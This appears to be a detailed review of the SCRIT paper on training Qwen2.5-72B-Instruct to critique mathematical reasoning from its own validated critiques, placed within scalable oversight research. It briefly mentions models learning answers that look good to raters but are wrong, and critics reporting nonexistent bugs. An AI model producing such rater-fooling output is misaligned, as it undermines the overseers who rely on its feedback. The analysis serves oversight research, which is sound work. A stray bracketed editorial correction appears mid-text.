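# SCRIT: training a language model to critique reasoning on its own critiques

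## Why models are trained to critique, and who teaches the critic

SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic) is a method for training a large language model to find and correct errors in worked solutions to mathematical and scientific problems. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model wrote critiques when given a correct solution, checked them itself, and discarded those that failed. It was then trained on the rest to critique without a correct solution. Tang and colleagues claim that the model became a better critic "without external supervision", meaning that no person or stronger model wrote critiques for it to imitate. They report relative gains of 10% on one measure and 19% on another.

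Here, a critique is a step-by-step assessment of whether a solution is right, where the first error is, and how to correct it. A critic is a model that writes critiques. The solution being assessed is called the student solution, though the "student" in these experiments is usually another language model.

### Scalable oversight

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that rate well. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warned that when they can't, a model may learn to produce answers that look good to the rater but are systematically wrong.

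Scalable oversight is the problem of giving reliable feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), focuses on how to train a model well when people have time to check only a little of what it does. Later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focused on the limits of human ability in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which considers systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of what a task requires. Tang and colleagues take their definition from Bowman's paper, so SCRIT should be judged against this harder version of the problem.

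In a small experiment, Bowman and colleagues also asked people to answer difficult exam questions, and questions about a long story they had no time to read, while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. The participants beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The analysis covers four people per task and a hundred questions, so it's little more than a proof of concept. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is still no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

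A critic might help because it is often easier to confirm a flaw that someone else has pointed out than to find it unaided. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a bug in code. One of their artificial tasks is a clearer example. A model has to assign true or false to a set of variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and a critique names one clause that fails. Anyone can confirm the critique by looking at the clause's three terms, without knowing how to solve the formula.

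There is some evidence that critiquing is also easier than answering, at least for people. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), human annotators got 66% of the mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam right when they answered directly, 83% when they critiqued existing answers, and 91% when they critiqued the critiques. Pooling the earlier attempts they were shown doesn't seem to explain these gains, since simple voting over the earlier judgments reached only 66% and 81% at the two later stages.

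Language models are not necessarily good critics by default. Saunders and colleagues tested how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed and how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear sign that the second ability caught up with the first as the models grew. A critic that can detect an error but not explain it is of little use to a human supervisor. Models therefore have to be taught to critique, and someone or something has to supply the examples.

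### People as teachers

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, paid people to summarize some aspect of a passage and to write critiques of summaries, and trained models to imitate what they wrote. For example, one summary placed a player's story about the video game Minecraft in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting is a video game. Evaluators found about 50% more flaws when they saw the trained model's critiques than when they worked unaided. When people had written summaries to mislead, evaluators who had the model's help also found the planted flaw 50% more often.

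Two years later another OpenAI team trained a model to critique code rather than summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which critiques people will prefer, and then used the reward model to train the critic, CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning.

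CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did in their own reviews. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

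### Stronger models as teachers

The other source of critiques is a better model. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in the usual method of training a smaller model on critiques written by GPT-4. Those critiques contain errors, which the smaller model learns to repeat. The paper's pipeline, MultiCritique, collected critiques from four models, had GPT-4 grade each remark, and merged the sound remarks into one critique. The critics usually had a reference answer to compare against. Lan and colleagues left it out for mathematics and coding, where they found that it made the critiques less varied, whereas SCRIT relies on such a comparison.

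In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher but checked its work against an answer key of correct final answers. They kept a critique of a wrong student solution only if it found an error and the rewritten solution reached the right answer, and a critique of a correct solution only if it found no errors. In a second stage, the trained model critiqued its own solutions, and a stronger model stepped in where it failed repeatedly.

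*SuperCorrect* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a large model, such as OpenAI's o1-preview or o1-mini, as the teacher. The teacher saw the correct solution while correcting a small model's reasoning. Yang and colleagues then trained the small model to prefer the teacher's corrections to its own, which it had written without seeing that solution. Showing the critic a correct solution therefore predates SCRIT. Tang and colleagues changed which model sees it. In SCRIT, the same model critiques first with the correct solution and later without it.

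### Three objections to borrowed critiques

Tang and colleagues criticize these approaches because the teacher's ability limits the critic's, human annotation and calls to stronger models are expensive, and the most capable model at any given time has no stronger model to learn from.

A teacher's ability limits its student less strictly than Tang and colleagues suggest. CriticGPT outperformed a sample of contractors from the same pool that had trained it. This was possible because a contractor who has planted a bug knows where it is, and can recognize a critique that finds it even if they would never have spotted the bug in someone else's code. Zheng and colleagues have GPT-4-Turbo attempt each critique several times, use the answer key to pick out a success, and train the student to do at the first attempt what the teacher managed once in several. They conclude that the teacher's performance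 does not necessarily limit the student's. MultiCritique seems closer to what Tang and colleagues describe. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 75.7% on a critique benchmark where GPT-4 scored 78.8%, though the student's size may explain that result as well as its teacher does. In the cases where a critic could surpass its teacher, good critiques were identified using a planted bug or an answer key rather than the teacher's judgment.

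Human critiques take a long time to write. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python took around fifty minutes per critique, and that collecting the training data took several months. At that rate, SCRIT's 170,000 training examples would take roughly 140,000 hours. The comparison is crude, since one task is code review and the other is mostly mathematics, but it gives a sense of the scale. Time is less of an objection to using stronger models as teachers, because they are far quicker than contractors.

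The lack of a teacher for the critic seems to be the most important objection, because it restates the scalable oversight problem of who checks the best available system.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The missing teacher is the objection that matters most, because it is scalable oversight restated: who checks the best system available?"]

OpenAI's o1-mini already existed and was a better critic than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Tang and colleagues use o1-mini for comparison, but they chose to train Qwen without a stronger teacher to find out what a model could do if there were none.

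### Rubber-stamping

The obvious way to train a critic without a teacher is to have the model critique solutions unaided, then train it on those critiques. Tang and colleagues tried this first. They found that this model, which they call a direct critic, often approved wrong steps without checking them, which they call rubber-stamping. In their illustration, the direct critic judges a flawed solution correct and gives misleading feedback.

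They link the habit to a well-known negative result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. Accuracy fell. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

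Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the use of an answer key. The experimenters had stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model could not go on to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the model kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

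The models Huang and colleagues studied rubber-stamped answers, and they also found fault with correct ones. In both cases, the models could not reliably tell right reasoning from wrong, so a critic trained on its own unaided verdicts would learn from the same kinds of mistakes.

Huang and colleagues tested prompting, not training, on models from 2023. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, later trained two of Google's Gemini models on their own attempts and improved self-correction by 15.6% on a mathematics benchmark and 9.1% on a coding one. But the choice of training data matters a good deal. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to spot and fix them. This brought no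 significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The artificial errors differed too much from the models' own, and a model that did catch its own mistake often repeated it.

### A new title and a narrower claim

The SCRIT paper, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic* (2025), has eleven authors from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen; two research institutes in the same city; and Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes the model they trained. They posted a preprint on 10 January 2025. That August, one of them announced on the paper's Hugging Face page that the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) had accepted it.

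In the preprint, *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) promised "genuine self-evolution of critique abilities" and presented mathematics as a testbed for it. For the COLM version, they dropped scalable oversight from the title, added experiments on scientific reasoning, and limited the claim to "domains with verifiable solutions". They had already acknowledged in the preprint's impact statement that using the method for subjective or ethical judgments would need careful examination.

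In the COLM version, Tang and colleagues clarify that SCRIT remains "within the scalable oversight paradigm" because it needs reference solutions but no ready-made critiques. Reference solutions have the right final answer, and the critic sees them only while the training data are being made. The claim holds for the critiques, but scalable oversight in Bowman's sense concerns work that people cannot easily check. Where an answer key exists, people can already tell which final answers are wrong.

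## How SCRIT makes its training data and learns from them

Errors in a solution are easier to find when you can compare it with a correct one, so SCRIT shows the model a correct solution while it writes its training critiques.

### Collecting student solutions

Tang and colleagues started from NuminaMath, a public collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems from elementary to olympiad level. They kept the 452,000 problems for which other Qwen models gave an answer that passed a quality check, and used those answers as the answer key. Seven models then each wrote one solution to every problem. The models ranged from mathematics specialists with 1.5 billion parameters to large general-purpose models such as Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V2.

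Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model that would become the critic, sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect by their final answers. Tang and colleagues kept a problem only if it had at least one solution of each kind, and took no more than 50,000 correct and 50,000 incorrect solutions from any one model. That left 665,000 pairs of a problem and a student solution, with half the solutions correct and half incorrect.

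This rule drops the problems that all seven models solved, which probably matters little. It also drops the problems that none of them solved, so the critic is never trained on the hardest problems in the collection.

Another weakness of sorting by final answer is that a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. For *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics checked solutions by Qwen and Llama models step by step. They found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with the right final answer on GSM8K, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of very hard problems. SCRIT's solutions came mostly from other models, but some of its reference solutions to hard problems presumably contain errors too.

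### From a reference solution to a critique

In the notation of Tang and colleagues, a critique is a tuple *c* = (*e*, *l*, *t*):

- *e* = [*e*₁, *e*₂, …] is the list of comments on the student's steps.
- *l* = (*y*, *j*) is the conclusion. Here *y* is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't, and *j* is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none.
- *t* is the correction, a rewritten solution with its own final answer.

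The contrastive critic writes a critique from a problem *p*, a student solution *s* and a reference solution, which the pipeline picks at random from the correct solutions to the same problem. If the student solution is itself correct, the pipeline picks a different correct solution as the reference. The critic therefore also trains on correct student solutions, because otherwise it might learn to find a fault in every solution.

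The model first analyses the reference solution on its own, noting the key concepts, critical steps and likely pitfalls. It then checks the student's steps one by one against this analysis and stops at the first error. Zheng and colleagues point out that steps after an error are hard to grade because they may follow correctly from a wrong value. The model then states its conclusion and writes a correction, which keeps the student's steps up to the error and completes the solution from there.

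Tang and colleagues expect the comparison to work even when the student used a different method from the reference, because valid solutions to the same problem share underlying concepts and key strategies.

In an invented example, the problem is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after 20% off. The student writes that 20% of $40 is $8 (step 1), so the original price was $40 + $8 = $48 (step 2). In the reference solution, $40 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was $40 / 0.8 = $50.

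| Stage | What the model sees | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | Problem, reference solution | The discount applies to the original price, so $40 is 80% of it. A likely mistake is to take 20% of the sale price. |
| Step-wise critique | Problem, student's steps, reference analysis | *e*₁: Step 1 is wrong. It takes 20% of the sale price, but the discount was 20% of the original price. |
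| Conclusion | Problem, student solution, step-wise critique | *l* = (0, 1) |
| Correction | Problem, student solution, step-wise critique | *t*: $40 is 80% of the original price, and $40 ÷ 0.8 = $50. |
| Self-validation | Problem, correction | (1, −1): the correction is right and has no wrong step. |
| Training | Problem, student solution | *e*, *l* and *t*, as above |

In self-validation, the same model acts as a direct critic, *g*, and judges the correction as if it were a new student solution. The rule is

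*v*(*c*) = 1 if *g*(*p*, *t*) = (1, −1), and *v*(*c*) = 0 otherwise.

The pipeline keeps a critique only if *v*(*c*) = 1. Of the 665,000 pairs, 342,000 (51.4%) yielded a critique that passed. Tang and colleagues then balanced the correct and incorrect student solutions, which left 170,000 training examples.

The last row of the table is where the model has to manage without help. The training input contains the problem and the student solution but no reference solution, and Tang and colleagues also removed the model's analysis of the reference from the text it learns to produce. Fine-tuning minimizes the loss

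*L*(*θ*) = −Σ log *f*_θ(*e*, *l*, *t* | *p*, *s*),

where *θ* stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the training examples. Lowering this loss raises the probability that the model, given only the problem and the student solution, will write the validated critique. In the example, it has to object to taking 20% of the sale price without first having read that $40 is 80% of the original.

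The training itself took little compute. One pass through the data in batches of 256, or about 660 updates, took several hours on 32 Nvidia A100 processors.

### Three ways to make critiques

Tang and colleagues tested how much the reference solution contributes by comparing the contrastive critic with two alternatives on the same problems and solutions. The direct critic gets no reference solution, and the bug-injection critic plants an error in a correct solution and then critiques the result. The researchers fine-tuned the model on each kind of critique and measured correction accuracy and error-identification F1. Correction accuracy is the share of cases in which the solution rewritten after the critique has the right final answer. Error-identification F1 is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracies on incorrect and correct solutions.

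Each cell below gives correction accuracy first and F1 second, in per cent.

| Training examples | Contrastive critic | Direct critic | Bug-injection critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 / 37.8 | 53.0 / 37.8 | 53.0 / 37.8 |
| 10,000 | 56.8 / 40.2 | 55.1 / 38.1 | 50.4 / 31.9 |
| 80,000 | 57.6 / 43.2 | 54.9 / 38.7 | 49.0 / 36.2 |
| 170,000 | 58.3 / 45.1 | – | – |

With all 170,000 examples, the contrastive critic reached 58.3 on correction accuracy and 45.1 on F1. The direct critic levelled off at around 55.1 and 38.7, and the bug-injection critic finished at 49.0 on correction accuracy, worse than the untrained model. The curves for these two alternatives appear to stop at 80,000 examples, so the fairest comparison is at that size, where the contrastive critic leads the direct critic by 2.7 points of correction accuracy and 4.5 points of F1.

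Training on unaided critiques helped a little. At 80,000 examples, the direct critic had gained 1.9 points of correction accuracy over the untrained model, while the contrastive critic had gained 4.6. On F1, the direct critic had gained 0.9 points and the contrastive critic 5.4. The reference solution therefore seems to matter most for telling right steps from wrong ones, the skill one would expect rubber-stamping to harm.

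Tang and colleagues use case studies to explain the results. They say the direct critic approves solutions without properly checking them, while the contrastive critic has to work out the concepts from the reference solution before it judges anything. But the contrastive critic may also do better because the reference includes the final answer, so it can tell that the student is wrong just by comparing answers. Testing a critic that saw the right answer but not the working would help to separate these explanations, and the comparison doesn't include one.

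Although the bug-injection critic knows what error it planted, the planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic slips and confused variables. One was a misunderstanding of a basic property of absolute values. Real mistakes are more varied and subtle, so the model was training on the wrong kind of error. Wu and colleagues failed to teach self-correction with artificial errors for a similar reason.

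This result is weak evidence against CriticGPT, whose planted bugs came from human contractors. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but the check still made the bugs noticeably subtler. SCRIT's bug-injection critic invented its own bugs without testing them against an existing critic.

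### A direct critic as the filter

The model often writes bad critiques even when given the reference solution. Tang and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the model approves every intermediate step, then rejects the final answer because it differs from the reference. In the shirt example, the model would accept that the discount was $8 and then say that the answer should be $50. Training on such critiques would only teach the model to reject answers without a reason, because it has no reference answer to compare with after training.

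Self-validation can catch this failure because the correction would put the discount at $8, add that to $40, and conclude that the shirt cost $50. The sum is obviously wrong, even without the reference solution. Tang and colleagues give a real case involving a trigonometric equation. The critic missed the first error, in step 12, and its correction ended in an answer that conflicted with the preceding steps. The validator rejected the critique because of this conflict.

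However, the validator is a direct critic, and Tang and colleagues had found that such critics tend to approve solutions without properly checking them. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in this role, taking a majority vote over eight attempts. On GSM8K, it approved 96.9% of correct solutions and located the first error in 62.8% of flawed ones. On OlympiadBench, those figures fell to 92.6% and 38.7%. These results somewhat understate its value as a filter, since a validator can reject a bad correction even if it identifies the wrong step as the error. Even so, it probably lets through a fair number of bad corrections to hard problems.

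The self-validation formula requires the model to approve the correction, but it doesn't compare the correction's final answer with the answer key. Tang and colleagues' claim that self-validation admits only critiques "leading to verifiably correct solutions" is therefore stronger than the formula supports. The key was available, and Critic-CoT had already used one to make this comparison.

An answer key couldn't have replaced the validator, though. The nonsensical correction in the shirt example ends in the right answer, $50, so a check against the key would pass it. But the check would catch wrong answers in plausible corrections that the validator had accepted. Using both would have taken little extra work, and it's unclear why Tang and colleagues didn't.

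The rule also doesn't cover the comments or the conclusion. If a critique places the first error too late, the correction keeps the student's earlier steps, so the validator can still find the real error. But if the critique places the error too early, the correction can replace sound steps with other sound steps and pass. A critique that reports a nonexistent error in a correct solution and then rewrites the solution correctly can also pass, though Critic-CoT's filter would have rejected it.

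Tang and colleagues offer only indirect evidence that the error locations are right. Most of the first errors that their critic found were in early steps, as were most of the errors that human experts marked in ProcessBench. This similarity is reassuring but weak evidence, because two critics can produce the same overall distribution and still disagree about individual solutions.

Judging a critique by its correction rather than by its verdict alone makes sense because a model can get better at verdicts without its critiques becoming much more useful. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on critiques that they had filtered mainly by verdict. The model's accuracy at judging solutions rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after acting on its critiques rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%.

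The self-validation filter helps despite its flaws. When Tang and colleagues removed it and trained on 10,000 examples, correction accuracy fell by 0.8 points, to 56.0, and F1 fell by 3.0 points, to 37.2, which is below the untrained model's 37.8. At this scale, then, training without the filter kept most of the gain in correction accuracy but none of the gain in F1.

The validator might improve if the pipeline runs again with the trained critic in both roles, a setup used in a later experiment. *Critique-Coder* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It describes a coding model trained by reinforcement learning to critique. The experimenters had the model critique each of its finished solutions 64 times and scored each solution by the number of approvals. The model still could not judge its own finished work reliably.

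### What the filter removes

Pass rates in self-validation fell steeply as the problems got harder. According to Tang and colleagues, 91.8% of critiques passed on GSM8K, 64.6% on the competition problems in MATH, 27.1% on olympiad problems and 22.1% on problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum. The pass rate also fell as the seven models gave more distinct answers to a problem, from 67.3% with two answers to 15.5% with seven. Pass rates varied much less with the model that wrote the student solution, ranging from 48.9% to 57.4%.

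The validator rejected nearly three-quarters of the critiques of olympiad problems, so it did not simply approve whatever it was given. The figures also suggest that reading a correct reference solution is often not enough for the model to write a sound correction. If the validator approved sound corrections about as often as it approved correct solutions in ProcessBench, most of the corrections it rejected were bad.

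The balance between correct and incorrect student solutions supports the same conclusion. If Tang and colleagues discarded only enough critiques to even out the two groups, about 85,000 of the 342,000 validated critiques were in one group and 257,000 in the other. The smaller group was probably the critiques of incorrect solutions, since a critique of a correct solution can pass validation by repeating what the student wrote. In that case, only about a quarter of the critiques of incorrect solutions passed.

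SCRIT therefore produces the least training data on the problems that are hardest for the model, which is a drawback for a method meant to help with scalable oversight.

However, it may not have hurt the test scores. In experiments with 10,000 examples, Tang and colleagues used the number of different answers as a rough measure of difficulty. Favouring easier problems raised F1 from 40.2 to 42.3, and favouring harder ones lowered it to 38.1. Correction accuracy fell slightly either way, by 0.6 and 1.0 points. Tang and colleagues suggest the model writes more precise critiques of simpler problems. They propose a curriculum that gradually gets harder but did not test one.

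Variety seems to matter more than difficulty for correction accuracy. Restricting the problems to GSM8K and MATH, instead of using all nine sources, lowered both correction accuracy and F1 by 1.4 points. Taking all the student solutions from a single model made less difference. Depending on the model, correction accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and F1 changed by between −1.0 and +0.7 points. Tang and colleagues report only one score for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

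The ratio of correct to incorrect student solutions had a clearer effect. With three correct solutions to every incorrect one, correction accuracy fell by 1.7 points and F1 by 2.1. With three incorrect solutions to every correct one, correction accuracy barely changed and F1 rose by 0.8. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model having to look for errors in incorrect solutions, while it only has to confirm that each step is fine in correct ones. More practice at confirming steps does little for a model that already tends to approve too much.

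## What the tests measured and what they found

Tang and colleagues measured correction accuracy with one test and error-identification F1 with another. The critic sees no reference solution in either.

### Scoring a critique by its correction

The first test is RealCritic, a benchmark built by the same eleven researchers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *RealCritic* that a critic's verdict on whether a solution is correct is a poor guide to the quality of its critique. For example, a critic can reject a wrong solution but blame a correct step. Graduate students assessed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's critiques of solutions to 100 problems from the MATH dataset. The model's verdicts were right 81.3% of the time, but nearly a third of the critiques with a right verdict were poor.

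In RealCritic, the critic critiques a solution, rewrites it, and is scored on the rewrite's final answer. The benchmark contains 2,093 questions from eight datasets. Five contain open-ended mathematics problems, from grade-school word problems to olympiad problems, and three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. Six open models wrote the solutions to be critiqued, and the researchers dropped any question that all six got right.

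The tests used solutions chosen to be hard to judge. When several models got a question wrong, the tests used the strongest model's solution, because its mistakes come with more detailed reasoning. When several got it right, the tests used the weakest model's solution, which is more likely to contain unclear or faulty steps.

In the SCRIT experiments, the critic was tested on three kinds of student solution: deliberately incorrect ones, a set in which half are correct, and the untrained Qwen model's own answers. The table gives correction accuracy for each, in per cent. The first column of figures is the score for leaving every solution unchanged.

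| Student solutions | No critique | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect | 0 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Balanced | about 50 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen's own | 64.0 | 61.7 | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| Average | – | 53.0 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

On the three-way average, training closed about two-thirds of the gap between Qwen and o1-mini, one of the best critics available at the time.

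### Two different figures of about 10%

In the preprint's abstract, Tang and colleagues claim an improvement of "up to" 10.3%, which is the percentage-point rise from 39.7 to 50.0 on deliberately incorrect solutions. In the COLM version, they claim a relative gain of 10.0%, which is close to the first figure only by coincidence. It is the rise in the three-way average from 53.0 to 58.3, or 5.3 percentage points.

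The preprint's figure comes from the scenario where gains are easiest. The set contains no correct solutions, so a critic can't lose marks by replacing a correct solution with a wrong one, and a critic that treated every solution as wrong and solved each problem afresh could do very well. The gains shrink as the share of correct solutions rises, from 10.3 points to 4.4 and then 1.2.

### One dataset supplies most of the gain

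The averages also hide large differences between datasets. This table gives the change in correction accuracy after training, in percentage points, calculated from the scores Tang and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Deliberately incorrect | Balanced | Qwen's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +8.8 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| MATH | +14.9 | +3.7 | −1.1 |
| College Math | +5.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | +7.7 | −1.5 | +0.4 |
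| OlympiadBench | +7.5 | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | +6.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| GPQA | +9.0 | −1.6 | +2.7 |
| MMLU-STEM | +23.3 | +22.6 | +7.9 |
| Average | +10.3 | +4.4 | +1.2 |
| Average without MMLU-STEM | +8.4 | +1.8 | +0.2 |

MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, accounts for 64% of the gain on the balanced set and 82% of the gain on Qwen's own solutions. The improvement on deliberately incorrect solutions is much broader, with scores rising by at least 5 points on every dataset. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, such as the 1.5-point fall on Minerva Math, which amounts to about four solutions.

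MMLU-STEM is an odd dataset to depend on, because models' scores on it fall unusually far after self-critique. In the RealCritic paper, Tang and colleagues had six models answer questions directly and then critique and correct their own answers. All six scored lower on MMLU-STEM after the critique, by between 9.2 and 35.6 points. The researchers suggest that self-critique is harder in specialized subjects, but the largest fall was for Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which evidently knew the material, since it had scored 86.3% answering directly.

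Another possible explanation is that some corrections gave a value where the marking expected an option's letter. Scores on GPQA, which is both specialized and multiple choice, also fell for all six models, by 1.0 to 23.1 points, which fits either explanation. On ARC-Challenge, the third multiple-choice set, five models lost 3 points or less and o1-mini gained 19.4, which is evidence against a format problem. Neither paper tests the format explanation. If it is even partly right, some of SCRIT's biggest gain came from writing answers in the expected form.

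The results on the balanced set suggest that, at least outside MMLU-STEM, the trained critic repairs more wrong solutions than before but also spoils more correct ones. Half of the solutions in that set are incorrect. If training improved the repair of those solutions as much as it did on the deliberately incorrect set, this alone would add about 5.2 points, half of 10.3. The actual gain was 4.4. Without MMLU-STEM, the expected gain is 4.2 points and the actual gain 1.8, a gap that corresponds to perhaps five more spoiled solutions in every hundred correct ones. This estimate is rough because the two sets contain different solutions. Still, training seems to have made the model more willing to object without making its objections equally more reliable.

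### Compared with no critique at all

Tang and colleagues compare the trained critic with the untrained one. Someone deciding whether to use a critic would also want a comparison with using no critic.

On the balanced set, leaving every answer unchanged scores about 50%, so the trained critic's 62.1% is a clear improvement. It did the most good on easier material such as GSM8K, where 94.1% of answers were right after its corrections. But it left fewer right answers than it started with on OlympiadBench (46.4%), Minerva Math (45.6%), and GPQA (29.5%), a set of graduate-level science questions.

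The critic doesn't seem to improve Qwen's own solutions. In the RealCritic paper, the untrained model scores 64.0% when it just answers the questions and 61.0% after it critiques and corrects its answers. SCRIT training appears to have recovered part of this loss, raising the score after critique to 62.9%, which is still 1.1 points below the untrained model's original score.

The 64.0 and the 62.9 come from different papers, whose runs differ slightly. For the untrained model's self-critique, one paper reports 61.0 and the other 61.7, with 57.2 and 57.7 on the balanced set. The 1.1-point gap between 64.0 and 62.9 is not much larger than these differences, so it is safer to conclude that the trained critic shows no sign of a benefit than that it does harm.

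Qwen's result was typical. Five of the six models that Tang and colleagues tested scored lower on average after self-critique, by 1.8 to 5.1 points, and Huang and colleagues had found much the same with older models. The sixth, o1-mini, rose from 59.3% to 62.6%. Its largest gain was on College Math, from 20.1% to 44.1%. The other models all scored above 40% there when answering directly, so o1-mini's low starting score may reflect how it wrote its answers as much as mistakes in its reasoning.

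When o1-mini critiqued Qwen's solutions, the score was 65.8%, compared with 64.0% without critiques. Useful critiques of Qwen's work were therefore possible, but they came from a stronger model.

### A better critic or a better solver

A rise in correction accuracy doesn't by itself show whether the model has become better at finding errors or at solving problems, because the same model writes both the critique and the corrected solution.

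A model asked to critique a student's work might ignore it and solve the problem itself. Tang and colleagues worded the prompt to discourage this and wrote an automatic check for critiques that solve first and criticize afterwards. Human annotators reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98 followed the required procedure, so the researchers left the check out of the final test. This rules out blatant shortcuts in most cases, but a model could still comment on each step and get the answer right because its mathematics has improved.

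There is good reason to think that training on critiques can improve problem-solving. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques written by GPT-4o, then had it solve problems without writing critiques. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training on GPT-4o's solutions to questions from the same source raised it to only 50.4%. When the critiques were kept about as short as ordinary solutions, the average still reached 55.2%, so their extra length doesn't explain most of the advantage.

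Wang and colleagues also had the model critique and refine its own answers. Although training on critiques had made the model better at solving problems, it did consistently worse with self-critique than when it answered directly, because it missed errors and objected to correct solutions.

The same could be true of SCRIT. About half of its 170,000 training examples critique an incorrect solution and end with a full rewritten one, so they train the model to solve problems as well as critique solutions. But Wang and colleagues trained a small model that had not been instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had already been trained extensively, so it probably had less to gain.

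Tang and colleagues report no test of how well the model solves problems on its own after training. Running it on the same 2,093 questions without a student solution would have taken little extra work. If its direct answers had improved as much as its corrections, most of the measured gain would have come from better problem-solving rather than better critiquing.

Another way to separate the two abilities is to have a different model write the correction. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code, training a critic on how well a fixed second model performs with the critic's feedback.

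### Finding the first error

The second test comes closer to measuring only the ability to find errors. It uses ProcessBench and PRM800K, an older collection of solutions to MATH problems in which people labelled individual steps. The original ProcessBench rules, set by Zheng and colleagues, require a critic to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Tang and colleagues changed these rules in two ways.

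First, the critic's correction must reach the right answer. The researchers had found cases where a critic named the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, for example, the critic located the error in step 2, as the human annotators had, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12.

Second, they also count an answer as correct if it names a step next to the one the annotators marked. Some errors span two steps, such as when a student misidentifies a pattern in one step and applies it in the next, and it can be debatable which step is the first mistake. The allowance is fairly generous for short solutions. Flawed GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps, so three of about five steps may count as right.

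Requiring a right answer makes the test harder, while the tolerance makes it easier. The untrained Qwen model averages 41.3 on the four ProcessBench datasets under the new rules, but Zheng and colleagues published a score of 61.2 for it, using a majority vote over eight attempts. For o1-mini, the figures are 65.2 and 87.9. The requirement for a right answer evidently has the larger effect. The trained critic's average of 50.1 therefore can't be compared with published ProcessBench scores, and the fact that it is below 61.2 doesn't mean that training made the model worse.

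| Error-identification F1 | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 23.7 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| ProcessBench: GSM8K | 68.9 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| ProcessBench: MATH | 50.9 | 60.0 | 81.1 |
| ProcessBench: OlympiadBench | 25.5 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| ProcessBench: Omni-MATH | 20.0 | 27.8 | 38.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

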